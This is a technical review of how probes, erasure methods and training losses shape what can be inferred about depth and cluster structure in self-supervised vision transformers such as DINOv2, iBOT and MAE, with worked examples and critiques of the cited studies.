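A low probe score is harder to interpret than a high one. If a linear probe poorly predicts how far each part of a room is from the camera, the encoder may have discarded that information. Alternatively, each patch token may contain its own depth in a form that no weighted sum can recover, or the information may be spread across several patches, so that no single token is enough.

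Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, using frozen features from the large versions of DINOv2, iBOT and MAE. They treat DINOv2 as self-distillation and iBOT as a hybrid of self-distillation and masking, although DINOv2's training also includes iBOT's masked loss.

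### Three probes of increasing capacity

The photographs come from NYU Depth V2, a collection of indoor scenes with measured depths. For each patch, Zhou and colleagues joined the tokens from layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 into one vector of 4,096 numbers. Their linear probe turns this vector into scores for 256 depth ranges. Their per-patch probe is a small neural network that can decode depth that is stored nonlinearly, but it uses only one patch at a time. DPT, the largest of the three, is a decoder that combines patches from across the image at several scales. Accuracy is the share of pixels for which the predicted and true depths differ by a factor of less than 1.25. For a wall 2 metres away, predictions between 1.6 and 2.5 metres count as correct.

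| Encoder | Linear probe | Per-patch nonlinear probe | DPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.916 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| iBOT | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.852 |
| MAE | 0.603 | 0.639 | 0.702 |

The per-patch probe predicts depth better than the linear probe, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to nonlinear coding within patches. DPT improves on the per-patch probe, which they attribute to information spread across patches. Both gains are largest for MAE, at 3.6 and 6.3 points, compared with 1.7 and 1.6 for DINOv2. The researchers conclude that DINOv2 stores depth in a form that a linear probe can use, while MAE spreads it across many patches.

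The comparison looks different if the gains are measured as a share of the linear probe's errors. DPT removes 39% of those errors for DINOv2, 25% for MAE and 18% for iBOT. Dispersal explains only a small part of MAE's deficit. MAE trails DINOv2 by 31 points with the linear probe and by 25 with DPT, so about four fifths of the gap remains when the decoder can use the whole image. Either MAE's features contain less information about depth, or they contain it in a form that even DPT can't recover.

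DPT's gain could also have causes other than dispersal. Neighbouring patches usually lie at similar depths, so a decoder that averages over them will make fewer errors even if each token contains only a noisy estimate of its own depth. DPT may also itself learn to estimate depth from edges and textures, which is the problem Hewitt and Liang raised about powerful probes. Running the three probes on an untrained encoder would show how much of each score comes from the decoder.

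### The same comparison with matched training images

DINOv2 also trained on a larger image collection than most encoders researchers compare it with, so its lead may not come from its training objective. Chen, Marks and Cheng (2024), in *Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning*, controlled for this by comparing 22 self-supervised encoders, all trained on ImageNet. They tested frozen features on eight tasks that need no knowledge of categories, such as estimating depth, finding which way surfaces face and separating objects from their background. For depth, they used a DPT decoder, NYU images and the same accuracy measure as Zhou and colleagues.

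iBOT reached 81.3% and the original DINO 79.4%, both as mid-sized vision transformers. The supplement to *Probing the Mid-level Vision Capabilities of Self-Supervised Learning* gives 66.2% for MAE, the lowest figure of the 22. Even an older network that had trained only on rearranging jigsaw pieces reached 71.2%. MAE's weakness therefore isn't a matter of having seen fewer images. DINOv2's lead over iBOT may well be, since the original DINO came out slightly behind iBOT when both trained on the same images.

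A decoder that suits some encoders better than others can't fully explain MAE's result either. In another of the eight tasks, Chen, Marks and Cheng matched points between two views of the same room by feature similarity alone, without a trained decoder. Matches fell within 20 pixels of the correct point 18.4% of the time for MAE and 41.1% for iBOT.

The finding that MAE stores depth badly applies to the original MAE models, and may not apply to all models trained by masked reconstruction. MaskFeat hides patches much as MAE does, but it predicts a summary of the edge directions in each hidden region instead of the pixel values. It reached 80.4% on depth and 50.5% on matching points, and Chen, Marks and Cheng attribute its advantage to that choice of target. Pixel targets can also work, since Yang and colleagues' enlarged MAE beat DINOv3 on indoor depth.

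ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how well an encoder captures depth. Across the 22 encoders, it explained 70% of the variance in performance at separating objects from backgrounds, but much less in tasks such as estimating surface directions in whole scenes. Among recent contrastive methods, those with better ImageNet scores tended to do worse on depth.

### The main directions of the linear probe

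Zhou and colleagues also asked how many directions in feature space the linear probe needs. Its weights form a matrix $W$, with a row for each depth range and a column for each feature. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_m \sigma_m\, u_m v_m^\top$$

Each $v_m$ is a direction in feature space, at right angles to the others. The vector $u_m$ is the pattern of scores that this direction adds across the depth ranges, and $\sigma_m$ is its strength, in descending order. With 256 depth ranges there are at most 256 pieces. Zhou and colleagues projected each feature vector $z$ onto the first $k$ directions and passed the result to the original probe, without retraining it:

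$$\tilde z_k = V_k V_k^\top z, \qquad W\tilde z_k = \sum_{m \le k} \sigma_m (v_m^\top z)\, u_m$$

Here $V_k$ has the first $k$ directions as its columns. The probe then behaves as if it had only those directions.

With 32 directions, MAE reached over 98% of its own full linear score, and iBOT behaved similarly. DINOv2 needed 64 or more. MAE's probe needed the fewest directions, which seems to contradict the claim that MAE disperses depth. Zhou and colleagues explain that a linear probe can recover only coarse depth from MAE, which takes few directions, but can recover finer detail from DINOv2, which takes more. The scores are consistent with this explanation, because 98% of MAE's full score is an accuracy of only about 0.59.

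The explanation works if dispersal means that information is spread across patches, because the rank test concerns only the directions within a single patch's vector. But Zhou and colleagues also write that MAE disperses depth across more dimensions, and the evidence for that is mixed. In single-layer tests, eight directions did nearly as well as the full probe up to layer 11 of DINOv2, whereas MAE lost accuracy from the start. In depth maps made from all four layers, DINOv2 showed a coherent room with eight directions, while MAE needed at least 64 to show the outlines of objects. The combined accuracy figures, however, are evidence against the claim.

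The number of directions also depends partly on the probe. The decomposition ranks directions by the size of the probe's weights, but a direction with large weights matters little if the features hardly vary along it. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the DINOv2 probe from different random starting points, the first 16 directions spanned nearly the same space each time, with a similarity above 0.93. Similarity was low when they compared 64 or more directions, so the later directions depend on where training started.

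### What the leftover features can show

To check that the depth information lies in the first $k$ directions, Zhou and colleagues removed those directions and passed what remained to the same frozen probe. Accuracy collapsed to below 0.18. They take this as evidence that the depth information the probe uses is largely confined to the directions they removed. But the probe's output on the leftover features is

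$$W(z - \tilde z_k) = \sum_{m > k} \sigma_m (v_m^\top z)\, u_m$$

which contains only the weakest pieces of the probe. At $k = 256$ nothing remains of the sum, and the probe would give every patch the same answer whatever the leftover features contained. Failure was nearly guaranteed.

An encoder might store depth twice, giving each patch the feature vector $(t,\ t+n)$, where $t$ is the patch's depth relative to the average and $n$ is a little independent noise. The best linear probe puts a weight of 1 on the first number and 0 on the second. Removing the probe's direction leaves $(0,\ t+n)$. The original probe now returns 0 for every patch, but a newly trained probe would recover depth almost perfectly from the second number.

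As a control, Zhou and colleagues kept $k$ random directions instead of the probe's own, and accuracy also collapsed. This control has the same weakness, because keeping 32 random directions out of 4,096 shrinks the probe's scores to 1/128 of their usual size on average. A probe trained on full-sized inputs will then fail even if the remaining features still contain information about depth.

Training a new probe on the leftover features would test whether the linearly readable depth is confined to the first $k$ directions. If the new probe succeeded, the encoder would contain depth redundantly, and 32 or 64 would only be the number of directions that were enough for one particular probe. The instability of the later directions hints at some redundancy, because it suggests that depth can be read from different sets of directions.

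Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, ran a version of this test with a single direction. The model was a vision transformer trained with labels, and the probe predicted each patch's depth as $w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is the patch token. Sanghavi removed the component of $h$ along the probe's weights,

$$h' = h - (h^\top \hat w)\,\hat w, \qquad \hat w = w/\lVert w\rVert$$

and the probe's error rose by between 49% and 165%, depending on the layer. Removing a random direction changed it by less than 1% at most layers. But $w^\top h'$ is always exactly 0, so the edited probe predicts $b$ for every patch. The rise in error measures how poor a guess that constant is, and its variation between layers has no bearing on how the model stores depth. Sanghavi acknowledges among the limitations that the test shows only that the probe needs the direction.

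### Layers, modules and pooling

A probe can also do badly because the researcher has probed the wrong layer. Zhou and colleagues estimated each layer's contribution to the linear probe by its share of the probe's squared weights. In DINOv2, layers 12 and 18 together had 72.5% and layer 24, the last, had 10.3%. The shares were more even in iBOT, at 22% to 28%, and in MAE, at 19% to 33%. These figures depend on the scale of the features. If one layer's vectors were twice as long, the probe could make the same predictions with weights half as large for that layer, and their squares would fall to a quarter.

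Separate probes on each layer avoid that problem. In DINOv2, accuracy peaked at layer 18 for surface directions, layer 21 for depth and layer 24 for labelling objects by category. The last layers apparently make categories easier to extract and geometry somewhat harder. In iBOT and MAE, accuracy for surface directions also peaked early, but depth and object categories had no clearly separate peaks. Sanghavi describes a similar order in the supervised model, with object boundaries peaking at layers 5 and 6 and depth at layer 8. But the average depth error was 0.875 metres at both layer 5 and layer 8, so the evidence that depth peaks later is weak.

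The position of a probe within a layer also matters. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 90,000 linear probes across 18 image classification datasets and 15 vision models, including versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3. They probed eight points within each layer, whereas most researchers probe only the layer's final output. In 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, the best point was inside the small network that processes each token, just after its nonlinear step. The layer's final output was best in 5.9%.

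For the large DINOv2 model, probing the best point in the best layer raised average accuracy from 78.0% to 80.4%, and accuracy on quick line drawings from 59.6% to 68.0%. These gains are optimistic because Odonnat and colleagues chose the best point using the test results. Always probing the nonlinear step of the last layer, which needs no search, recovered about 42% of the gain on average across all the models. Part of that may come from vector size, because the vectors at that step generally have more dimensions than the layer's output, and a probe benefits from extra features even when they are random. The experiments cover only classification, so they don't show where depth is easiest to read.

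Researchers usually average the patch tokens to get one vector for a whole image, which can also hide information. Shkolnikov (2026) used averaged tokens to predict how far each finger was bent in photographs of hands, training on 6,400 photographs and testing on 1,600. Five encoders, including DINOv3 and CLIP, did about equally well, with an R² between 0.547 and 0.559, although centred kernel alignment, which measures how alike two feature spaces are, found large differences between some of them. DINOv2 reached 0.523, and two networks trained only on ImageNet labels reached 0.379 and 0.405. As with depth, DINOv2 did best shortly before the last layer. Its R² rose from 0.11 at layer 4 to 0.52 at layer 20, then slipped to 0.51 at the last layer.

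Shkolnikov found that averaging DINOv2's tokens made it harder to recover the direction people's heads were facing. A probe on the averaged tokens had an R² of 0.532, and 0.052 for sideways tilt alone. A probe that learned how heavily to weight each patch raised these figures to 0.892 and 0.779. The averaged result alone would have suggested that DINOv2 barely encodes tilt. The heads filled only part of each picture, so averaging mixed their patches with a lot of background. For tightly cropped objects, learned weighting brought no gain.

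The size of the improvement is uncertain because Shkolnikov used the test images to decide when to stop training the weighted probe, and those images showed only four people. It is also unclear which patches matter, since removing the 100 patches with the longest vectors from DINOv3's features lowered R² for heads by 0.126, compared with 0.107 for 100 random patches.

### Erasure as a test of use

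None of these probes can show whether an encoder uses depth, because they don't change its computation. Testing whether it does requires removing the depth information partway through the encoder, running the rest of it, and measuring what changes.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, a language model that predicts words. The researchers trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Retraining at every step avoids the weakness in Zhou and colleagues' leftover test. They then passed the edited vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. As one control, they removed the same number of random directions. As another, they gave the true labels back to see whether the model could recover.

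BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any information was removed from its vectors. Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered this to 62%, compared with 90% after removing the same number of random directions. Removing information about where phrases begin left accuracy at 94%, although a probe could detect phrase beginnings 85% of the time, against 59% for guessing. BERT's vectors contained that information, but the word-prediction layer did not use it. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal lowered word-prediction accuracy, though six is a small sample.

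The method can be destructive. To erase the grammatical relations between words, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of the 768 directions, which left an accuracy of 7%. Removing as many directions at random left 12%, so this result is weak evidence that the relations themselves mattered.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated removals with a single formula. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average feature vector, which is equivalent to zero covariance between the features and the labels. For a single numerical property $y$, such as depth, the formula reduces to

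$$r(x) = x - \frac{\hat y(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)}\, c$$

where $\hat y(x)$ is the best linear prediction of $y$ from $x$, measured from its mean, and $c$ lists the covariance of each feature with $y$. In the encoder that stores depth twice, $\hat y$ is $t$ and both features covary equally with depth, so the formula subtracts $t$ from each number and turns $(t,\ t+n)$ into $(0,\ n)$. A new linear probe would find nothing. The formula also makes the smallest change, on average, that achieves this. Projecting at right angles to $c$ would erase depth as well, but it would leave $(-n/2,\ n/2)$ and so disturb the noise unnecessarily.

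*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear predictors may still recover a property after linear erasure. The later layers of a transformer are nonlinear, so a model whose behaviour doesn't change after linear erasure may still be using the property. This would be a particular concern with MAE, since the per-patch nonlinear probe improved on the linear one more for MAE than for DINOv2 or iBOT.

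The clearest results in vision concern properties other than depth. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to decide whether two patches belong to the same object. A linear probe is poorly suited to this because it scores each patch separately and adds the scores, so it can't check whether the two match. A probe that multiplies features of the two patches was right 90.2% of the time on the large DINOv2 model and 76.3% on MAE. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. They report that removing this signal from a model's activations hurt performance on downstream tasks and worked against the training objective, which suggests that the model uses it.

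Exactly what they removed is less certain. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reports that the signal weakens with the distance between patches, regardless of the object's size. Much of the signal may therefore reflect whether patches are close together and similar. The paper recommends intervening on positional information to find the cause.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, swapped information between images instead of erasing it. They copied individual tokens from one image to another inside a vision transformer that had learned to count black shapes. In the middle layers, copying a shape's token from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though that shape was in both images and a probe could extract little about the total from such tokens. In the final layers, a probe could read the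 total from these tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying them had no effect. This is partly because the answer comes from the class token, which patch tokens have little or no opportunity to influence in the last layers. Researchers nevertheless very often probe final-layer patch tokens.

Shkolnikov found a similar mismatch in a small Qwen model that answers questions about images in words. A linear probe on the model's features estimated finger angles with an average error of 7.3 degrees, while its written answers were off by 20.0 degrees at best. Light fine-tuning on 2,000 images brought the written answers to within 7.5 degrees, so the features probably already contained the information and the model had not learned to report it.

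Zhou and colleagues' experiments don't test whether DINOv2, iBOT and MAE use the depth information they store, because the edited vectors go straight to the probe and never back into the encoder. A direct test would erase depth from a middle layer, retrain probes to confirm that it was gone, and run the remaining layers on the edited vectors. For DINOv2 and iBOT, the test would measure how much worse the student matches the teacher. For MAE, it would measure the error in the reconstructed pixels.

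## How the training loss decides which clusters form

The loss used to train an encoder favours some groupings of images over others, so clusters in its feature space are not necessarily better evidence than a probe's score, even though finding them requires no labels. In *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) argued that many self-supervised losses favour features that sort images into groups of roughly equal size, even if the categories people care about differ greatly in size. They call this an overlooked prior, meaning an assumption about the data that is built into the method. Their argument starts from k-means, which also favours clusters of similar size.

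### Why k-means prefers equal groups

Suppose an encoder outputs a single number for each dog photograph. Half of the beagles are at 0 and half at 3, and all the whippets are at 7. An analyst uses k-means to divide the photographs into two groups, with the aim of minimising the total squared distance from the points to their group's centre. The best grouping is either beagles and whippets, or the beagles at 0 and everything else.

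| Photographs | Cost of grouping by breed | Cost of splitting the beagles |
|---|---|---|
| 90 beagles, 10 whippets | 202.5 | 130.9 |
| 50 beagles, 50 whippets | 112.5 | 266.7 |

With all 90 beagles in one group, the centre is at 1.5, so each beagle adds 1.5² to the loss, for a total of 202.5. In the other grouping, the beagles at 0 add nothing, and the 45 beagles at 3 share a centre at about 3.7 with the ten whippets, which adds 130.9. That total is lower, so k-means splits the beagles. If the positions stay the same but there are equal numbers of each breed, k-means separates the breeds instead. The result changes when whippets make up about 16% of the collection.

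The reason is that the points' total squared distance from their overall mean $\bar x$ is the same for every grouping. For two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ points, with centres a distance $d$ apart and $N$ points in all, it divides into two parts:

$$\sum_x \lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2 = \text{cost} + \frac{n_1 n_2}{N}\,d^2$$

The loss is therefore lowest when $n_1n_2d^2/N$ is largest, and for a given distance this happens when the groups are equal. With 90 beagles, grouping by breed puts the centres 5.5 apart, while splitting the beagles puts them only 3.7 apart. But $n_1n_2/N$ rises from 9 for groups of 90 and 10 to 24.75 for groups of 45 and 55, so splitting the beagles still gives the lower loss. More equal groups don't always have the lower loss. If all the beagles were at 0, grouping by breed would have zero loss, and k-means would choose it whatever the group sizes.

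The same cost can be written without any centres, and this form connects k-means to the training losses. For two members $x$ and $x'$ of a group with mean $\mu$,

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert^2 = \lVert x-\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert x'-\mu\rVert^2 - 2(x-\mu)\cdot(x'-\mu)$$

Now add this up over all ordered pairs in a group of $n$ points. The last term vanishes, because deviations from a mean sum to 0. Each of the first two terms gives $n$ times the group's cost, so dividing by $2n$ gives the cost itself. Over all groups $X_k$,

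$$\sum_k\sum_{x\in X_k}\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2 = \sum_k\frac{1}{2|X_k|}\sum_{x,x'\in X_k}\lVert x-x'\rVert^2$$

Among the 90 beagles, 4,050 ordered pairs are 3 apart, and 4,050 × 9 / 180 is again 202.5.

### The same preference in the training losses

VICReg is a self-supervised method that trains two views of an image to have similar vectors, with a second part of the loss to prevent collapse. In the simplified form that Assran and colleagues analyse, the loss is

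$$\alpha\,\lVert \mathrm{Cov}(Z)-I\rVert^2 + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{i,j}G_{ij}\,\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector for view $i$, and $G_{ij}$ is 1 if views $i$ and $j$ come from the same image and 0 otherwise. $\mathrm{Cov}(Z)$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The second term is the pairwise k-means cost, up to a constant, with the views of each image as one group. VICReg training reduces this cost by moving the vectors, rather than by changing the groups as k-means does. The first term keeps the groups' centres at right angles to one another.

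This derivation doesn't quite establish a preference for classes of equal size. Each of its groups consists of the views of one image, and every image has the same number of views by design. Unequal classes can also satisfy the covariance term. For example, a feature that is 3 for a tenth of the images and −1/3 for the rest has mean 0 and variance 1, as the term requires. For VICReg, the claim therefore depends more on experiments than on the proof.

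Assran and colleagues extend the argument to SimCLR by citing a proof that the two losses are equivalent under certain conditions. A direct calculation makes the preference clearer, because SimCLR compares vectors of length 1, so an encoder can't compensate for a small class by placing it further out. Suppose an encoder puts every image in one of $K$ directions at right angles to one another, with a share $p_k$ of the images in direction $k$. At a low temperature, nearly all of the sum in the denominator of SimCLR's loss comes from views in the same direction. The average logarithm of that sum is then approximately

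$$\log(2N) + \frac{1}{\tau} + \sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

The last term is the negative entropy of the groups' shares of the images, which is lowest when the shares are equal. For two groups, it is −0.69 if they are equal and −0.33 if they hold 90% and 10% of the images. The rest of the loss is the same in both cases, so the equal groups have a lower total loss.

Masked Siamese Networks (MSN), a method that matches a partly hidden view of an image to a complete one through a set of prototypes, has an entropy term in its loss:

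$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n H(p_n^+,p_n) - \lambda H(\bar p)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between $p_n$ and $p_n^+$, which contain the probabilities that the two views of image $n$ belong to each prototype. The second term rewards high entropy in the average assignment, $\bar p$. For the 90 beagles and 10 whippets, that entropy is 0.33 when the prototypes follow breed and 0.69 when they split the beagles. SwAV's balancing rule is stricter and amounts to a version of k-means with fixed group sizes.

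DINOv3 inherits this rule from SwAV. *Learning the Relation between Similarity Loss and Clustering Loss in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes DINO's running mean as another way to counter unbalanced clusters. *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering* (2026) still adds an entropy term to spread images evenly over clusters.

A loss can also favour having no clusters. One part of the loss in *LeJEPA* (2025) pushes the features towards a Gaussian distribution, which has one dense centre and no separate groups. If the features matched this distribution exactly, they would form no clusters, however many kinds of thing the photographs showed.

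### Changing the batches but not the images

Most of these losses compute their spreading term from one batch at a time, so the mix of images in a batch should affect what the encoder learns. Assran and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with two ways of filling batches. Balanced batches contained equal numbers of images from 960 of the 1,000 classes. The other batches contained only eight classes for SimCLR, two for VICReg, and either two (according to the paper's main text) or ten (according to its appendix) for MSN. Each image was equally likely to appear under either method, because a class was 480 times less likely to enter a two-class batch than a balanced one but contributed 480 times as many images when it did.

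With few classes per batch, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11.2 points for SimCLR and by 17.7 points for both MSN (from 77.1% to 59.4%) and VICReg (from 69.1% to 51.4%). It fell by 0.1 points for the masked autoencoder MAE, which has no spreading term, and by 0.8 points for data2vec, which compares views as the first three methods do but avoids collapse without using batch statistics. MAE is the better control because its accuracy with balanced batches, 65.9%, was close to SimCLR's 66.9%. data2vec started at only 41.5%, so it had less accuracy to lose.

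On a test of distance in computer-drawn scenes, however, the scores of SimCLR, MSN and VICReg rose by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Assran and colleagues also used an image generator to visualise MSN's prototypes. After training on balanced batches, most prototypes corresponded to recognisable categories. After training on imbalanced batches, they corresponded to shape, pose or texture. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) attributes this to the encoder learning the features that best distinguish the images in a batch. Category distinguishes images well in a batch with hundreds of categories, but if the whole batch is beagles and whippets, the encoder needs features that distinguish one beagle from another.

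This is strong evidence that the losses respond to what is in the batch, since the images were the same overall. It is weaker evidence about unequal classes, because every batch had equal numbers of images from each class it contained. The experiment varied how many classes appeared together. In an eight-class batch, about one in eight of the images that SimCLR pushes away from a beagle are also beagles, compared with about one in 960 in a balanced batch.

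### Changing the preferred cluster sizes

To test unequal classes, Assran and colleagues changed MSN's loss so that it could favour any chosen set of cluster sizes. In a small demonstration, they put a handwritten digit in the corner of greyscale photographs. The digits followed a mild power law, a distribution in which a few items are common and many are rare. The most common digit was in about 20% of the pictures and the rarest in 6%. An image's nearest neighbours in feature space had the same digit when the loss favoured this power law, but the encoder discarded the digit when the loss favoured equal clusters. The effect is probably exaggerated, since the term for cluster sizes had a weight of 100 here, compared with 1 in the batch experiment.

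The effect was much smaller on real data. iNaturalist 2018 contains about 430,000 photographs of 8,142 species, some with far more photographs than others. When a model was trained on it with equal-sized clusters as the target, a linear probe identified species with 29.1% accuracy. A power-law target raised this to 30.1%, and the true species frequencies, which a researcher wouldn't normally know, raised it to 32.1%. These gains were smaller than the drop caused by using the wrong target. On ImageNet, where the classes are nearly equal in size, the power law lowered species accuracy from 41.9% to 22.0%.

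Another remedy is to balance the data. When Assran and colleagues drew more training images from iNaturalist's rare species, accuracy fell to 23.4%, perhaps because the encoder saw the same few photographs repeatedly. A larger pool of images may avoid this problem, and balancing may partly explain why DINOv3's curated images improved species identification.

*Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) distinguishes two problems with rare classes. A small batch is a poor sample of the dataset, and the dataset itself may have unequal numbers of images per class. The paper's method periodically encodes every training image and calculates where each vector should go so that the vectors for the whole dataset are well spread. It stores these positions as targets for training in small batches.

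They tested it on medical images after removing many examples of some classes. Recall for those classes, the share of their images that a classifier labels correctly, was about 10 points higher than with ordinary SimCLR and 6 to 9 points higher than with a batch-level version of the Gaussian loss. But using the full dataset corrects the sampling error, not the class imbalance. As they removed more examples, the full-dataset loss pushed the rare images in a direction increasingly different from the direction it would have pushed them if every class had counted equally.

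### A clustering loss applied to neurons

Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, added a clustering loss to test whether clusters exist. Neurons in the retina fall into distinct functional types. It is less clear whether excitatory neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex do the same or form a continuum, and estimates of the number of types range from 20 to 50. The paper's network predicts how neurons in seven mice respond to greyscale images. It learns a weight vector for each neuron, so each point in its feature space represents a neuron.

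Their loss works by making uncertain assignments more certain. If $q_{ij}$ is the current probability that neuron $i$ belongs to cluster $j$, the target is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{q_{ij}^2/f_j}{\sum_{k} q_{ik}^2/f_k}, \qquad f_j = \sum_i q_{ij}$$

With two clusters of equal size, squaring turns a neuron's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 into targets of about 0.69 and 0.31. Dividing by the cluster size $f_j$ favours small clusters, which stops large ones from dominating. If the first cluster were nine times as large as the second, the neuron's targets would be 0.2 and 0.8. Training minimises the prediction error plus $\beta$ times the mismatch between $p$ and $q$.

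As $\beta$ increased, two-dimensional plots of the neurons showed more clearly separated groups, though such plots can distort the data. Agreement between training runs, measured with the adjusted Rand index (1 for identical groupings, 0 for chance agreement), was roughly double that from clustering an ordinary model's vectors. But when Nellen and colleagues tried 5 to 60 clusters in steps of 5, agreement had no clear peak, although they would have expected one at the true number of types. Above a $\beta$ of 10,000, the groups in the plots kept separating, but predictions got worse and agreement stopped improving. The loss was apparently creating groups by removing real differences between neurons.

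They concluded that these neurons probably form a continuum. To check that the method can find real types, they applied it to a marmoset retina with four known cell types, where it reached an index of 0.96 and matched those types almost perfectly. That case, with 145 labelled cells, was much easier, so the method could still miss 30 overlapping types in the cortex. Other studies of the shapes and electrical properties of these neurons also found no clear boundaries, which makes the conclusion more credible.

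The doubled agreement shows why repeatability isn't enough to establish that clusters reflect distinct groups in the data. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) distinguishes getting the same representation from every training run from recovering the variables that produced the data. Runs trained with the same loss can all produce the same artefacts of that loss, and data that vary continuously could still give partly repeatable clusters if some regions are denser than others.

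Good clustering scores don't guarantee that the same clusters will form in each training run. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained image classifiers on broad categories and checked whether clustering their features recovered the narrower categories within each. Different training runs did about equally well by this measure but assigned the images to clusters very differently. Most of these networks learned from labels, so the result may not carry over fully to self-supervised encoders. Anyone interpreting a particular cluster should still check whether it reappears when the encoder is retrained.

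### Class clusters that emerge without labels

One reason to trust clusters is that they can match categories the encoder was never given. In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues trained VICReg on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, then assigned each training image to the class whose average vector was closest. About 41% of these assignments were correct, compared with 1% for guessing. On new images, the method worked slightly better with VICReg's features than with those of a network trained on the labels.

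The encoder first learned to group the altered copies of each image, which the loss directly rewards. This grouping soon levelled off, but the class clusters kept improving long afterwards. During that time, the part of the loss that matches the copies hardly changed, while the part that prevents collapse continued to fall. Ben-Shaul and colleagues infer that this second part drives the class clusters, but they acknowledge that they can't explain how. They also observed only that the two changed together, and didn't vary the second part to test its effect on the clusters.

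The loss's preference for equal groups partly explains why the clusters match CIFAR-100's classes, which all contain the same number of images. But there are vastly more ways to divide the images into 100 equal groups, almost all of them meaningless. Ben-Shaul and colleagues tested arbitrary groupings by using the outputs of an untrained network as labels. During training, VICReg's features became much better at predicting the real classes but barely improved at predicting these labels. Something besides group size must therefore make the clusters match the classes, such as visual resemblance, the choice of image alterations or the network's architecture. Because its classes are equal in size, CIFAR-100 can't show how unequal class sizes would affect the clusters.

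### When training provably recovers hidden variables

Identifiability theorems give conditions under which an encoder must recover the hidden variables that produced the images, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. A rotation preserves distances, so any clusters in the resulting feature space would also exist among the hidden variables.

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved a theorem of this kind for the InfoNCE loss. They treat each image as $x = g(z)$, where $z$ contains hidden variables such as an object's position and the lighting, and make four main assumptions:

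- The hidden variables are spread evenly over a sphere.
- For a view with hidden variables $z$, the matching view has hidden variables $\tilde z$ with probability density proportional to $e^{\kappa z\cdot\tilde z}$. Small changes are then more likely than large ones, and equally likely in every direction.
- Different hidden variables never produce the same image.
- The loss compares each image with infinitely many others, and the encoder $f$ reaches the lowest possible loss.

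The loss is lowest when the similarity of two feature vectors reflects how much more likely the second view is as a partner of the first than as a random image:

$$\frac{f(x)\cdot f(\tilde x)}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(\tilde z\mid z)}{p(\tilde z)} + \text{constant}$$

The first assumption makes $p(\tilde z)$ the same everywhere, and the second makes $\log p(\tilde z\mid z)$ equal to $\kappa z\cdot\tilde z$ plus a constant. If the encoder can also learn the right overall scale, the dot products between feature vectors are proportional to those between the hidden variables. Only rotations and reflections, possibly with rescaling, keep dot products proportional, so $f$ recovers $z$ up to one of these transformations.

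The first assumption rules out clusters, so this theorem can't be used to show that a cluster is real. Without that assumption, $p(\tilde z)$ is nine times as large in a region where images are nine times as common, and by the formula the ideal similarity of a matching pair there is lower by $\log 9$, or 2.2. At a temperature of 0.1, that is a drop of 0.22 in cosine similarity. So the loss pushes common images further apart than rare ones, which also helps to explain the preference for equal groups.

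Mild violations of the assumptions may matter little in practice. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated ten hidden variables and tried several distributions that broke the first two assumptions. A linear map from the learned features still recovered the variables with an R² of at least 0.98, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 from the raw observations. Recovery became much worse only when the images as a whole were more concentrated than the two views of one image, because matching views were then no closer than unrelated images.

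The second assumption is further from real training. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *InfoNCE* that heavy cropping changes some hidden variables drastically and blurring changes others moderately, while an object's category stays the same. They proved a version of the theorem for variables that change by different amounts, using a loss that learns a separate weight for each variable. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this loss recovered more of the information that ordinary training discards, but classification accuracy fell. An encoder with cleaner class clusters may therefore preserve less information about what is in the images.

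The third assumption fails whenever one object hides another, because the hidden object could move without changing the picture. The fourth can't hold exactly. For example, SimCLR compared each view with only 8,190 others from different images in Assran and colleagues' experiment. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that the theorems don't account for how a network is initialized or how training proceeds, although training can stall before reaching the lowest loss. The theorems also apply to the vectors that enter the loss, which can differ greatly from the encoder's output, as the rotation probes on SimCLR showed.

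Later theorems allow the hidden variables to form clusters. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) shows that some models that predict one view's vector from another's can recover the hidden variables whatever their distribution. The proof still requires that the model reach the lowest possible loss and that its predictions take a Gaussian form.

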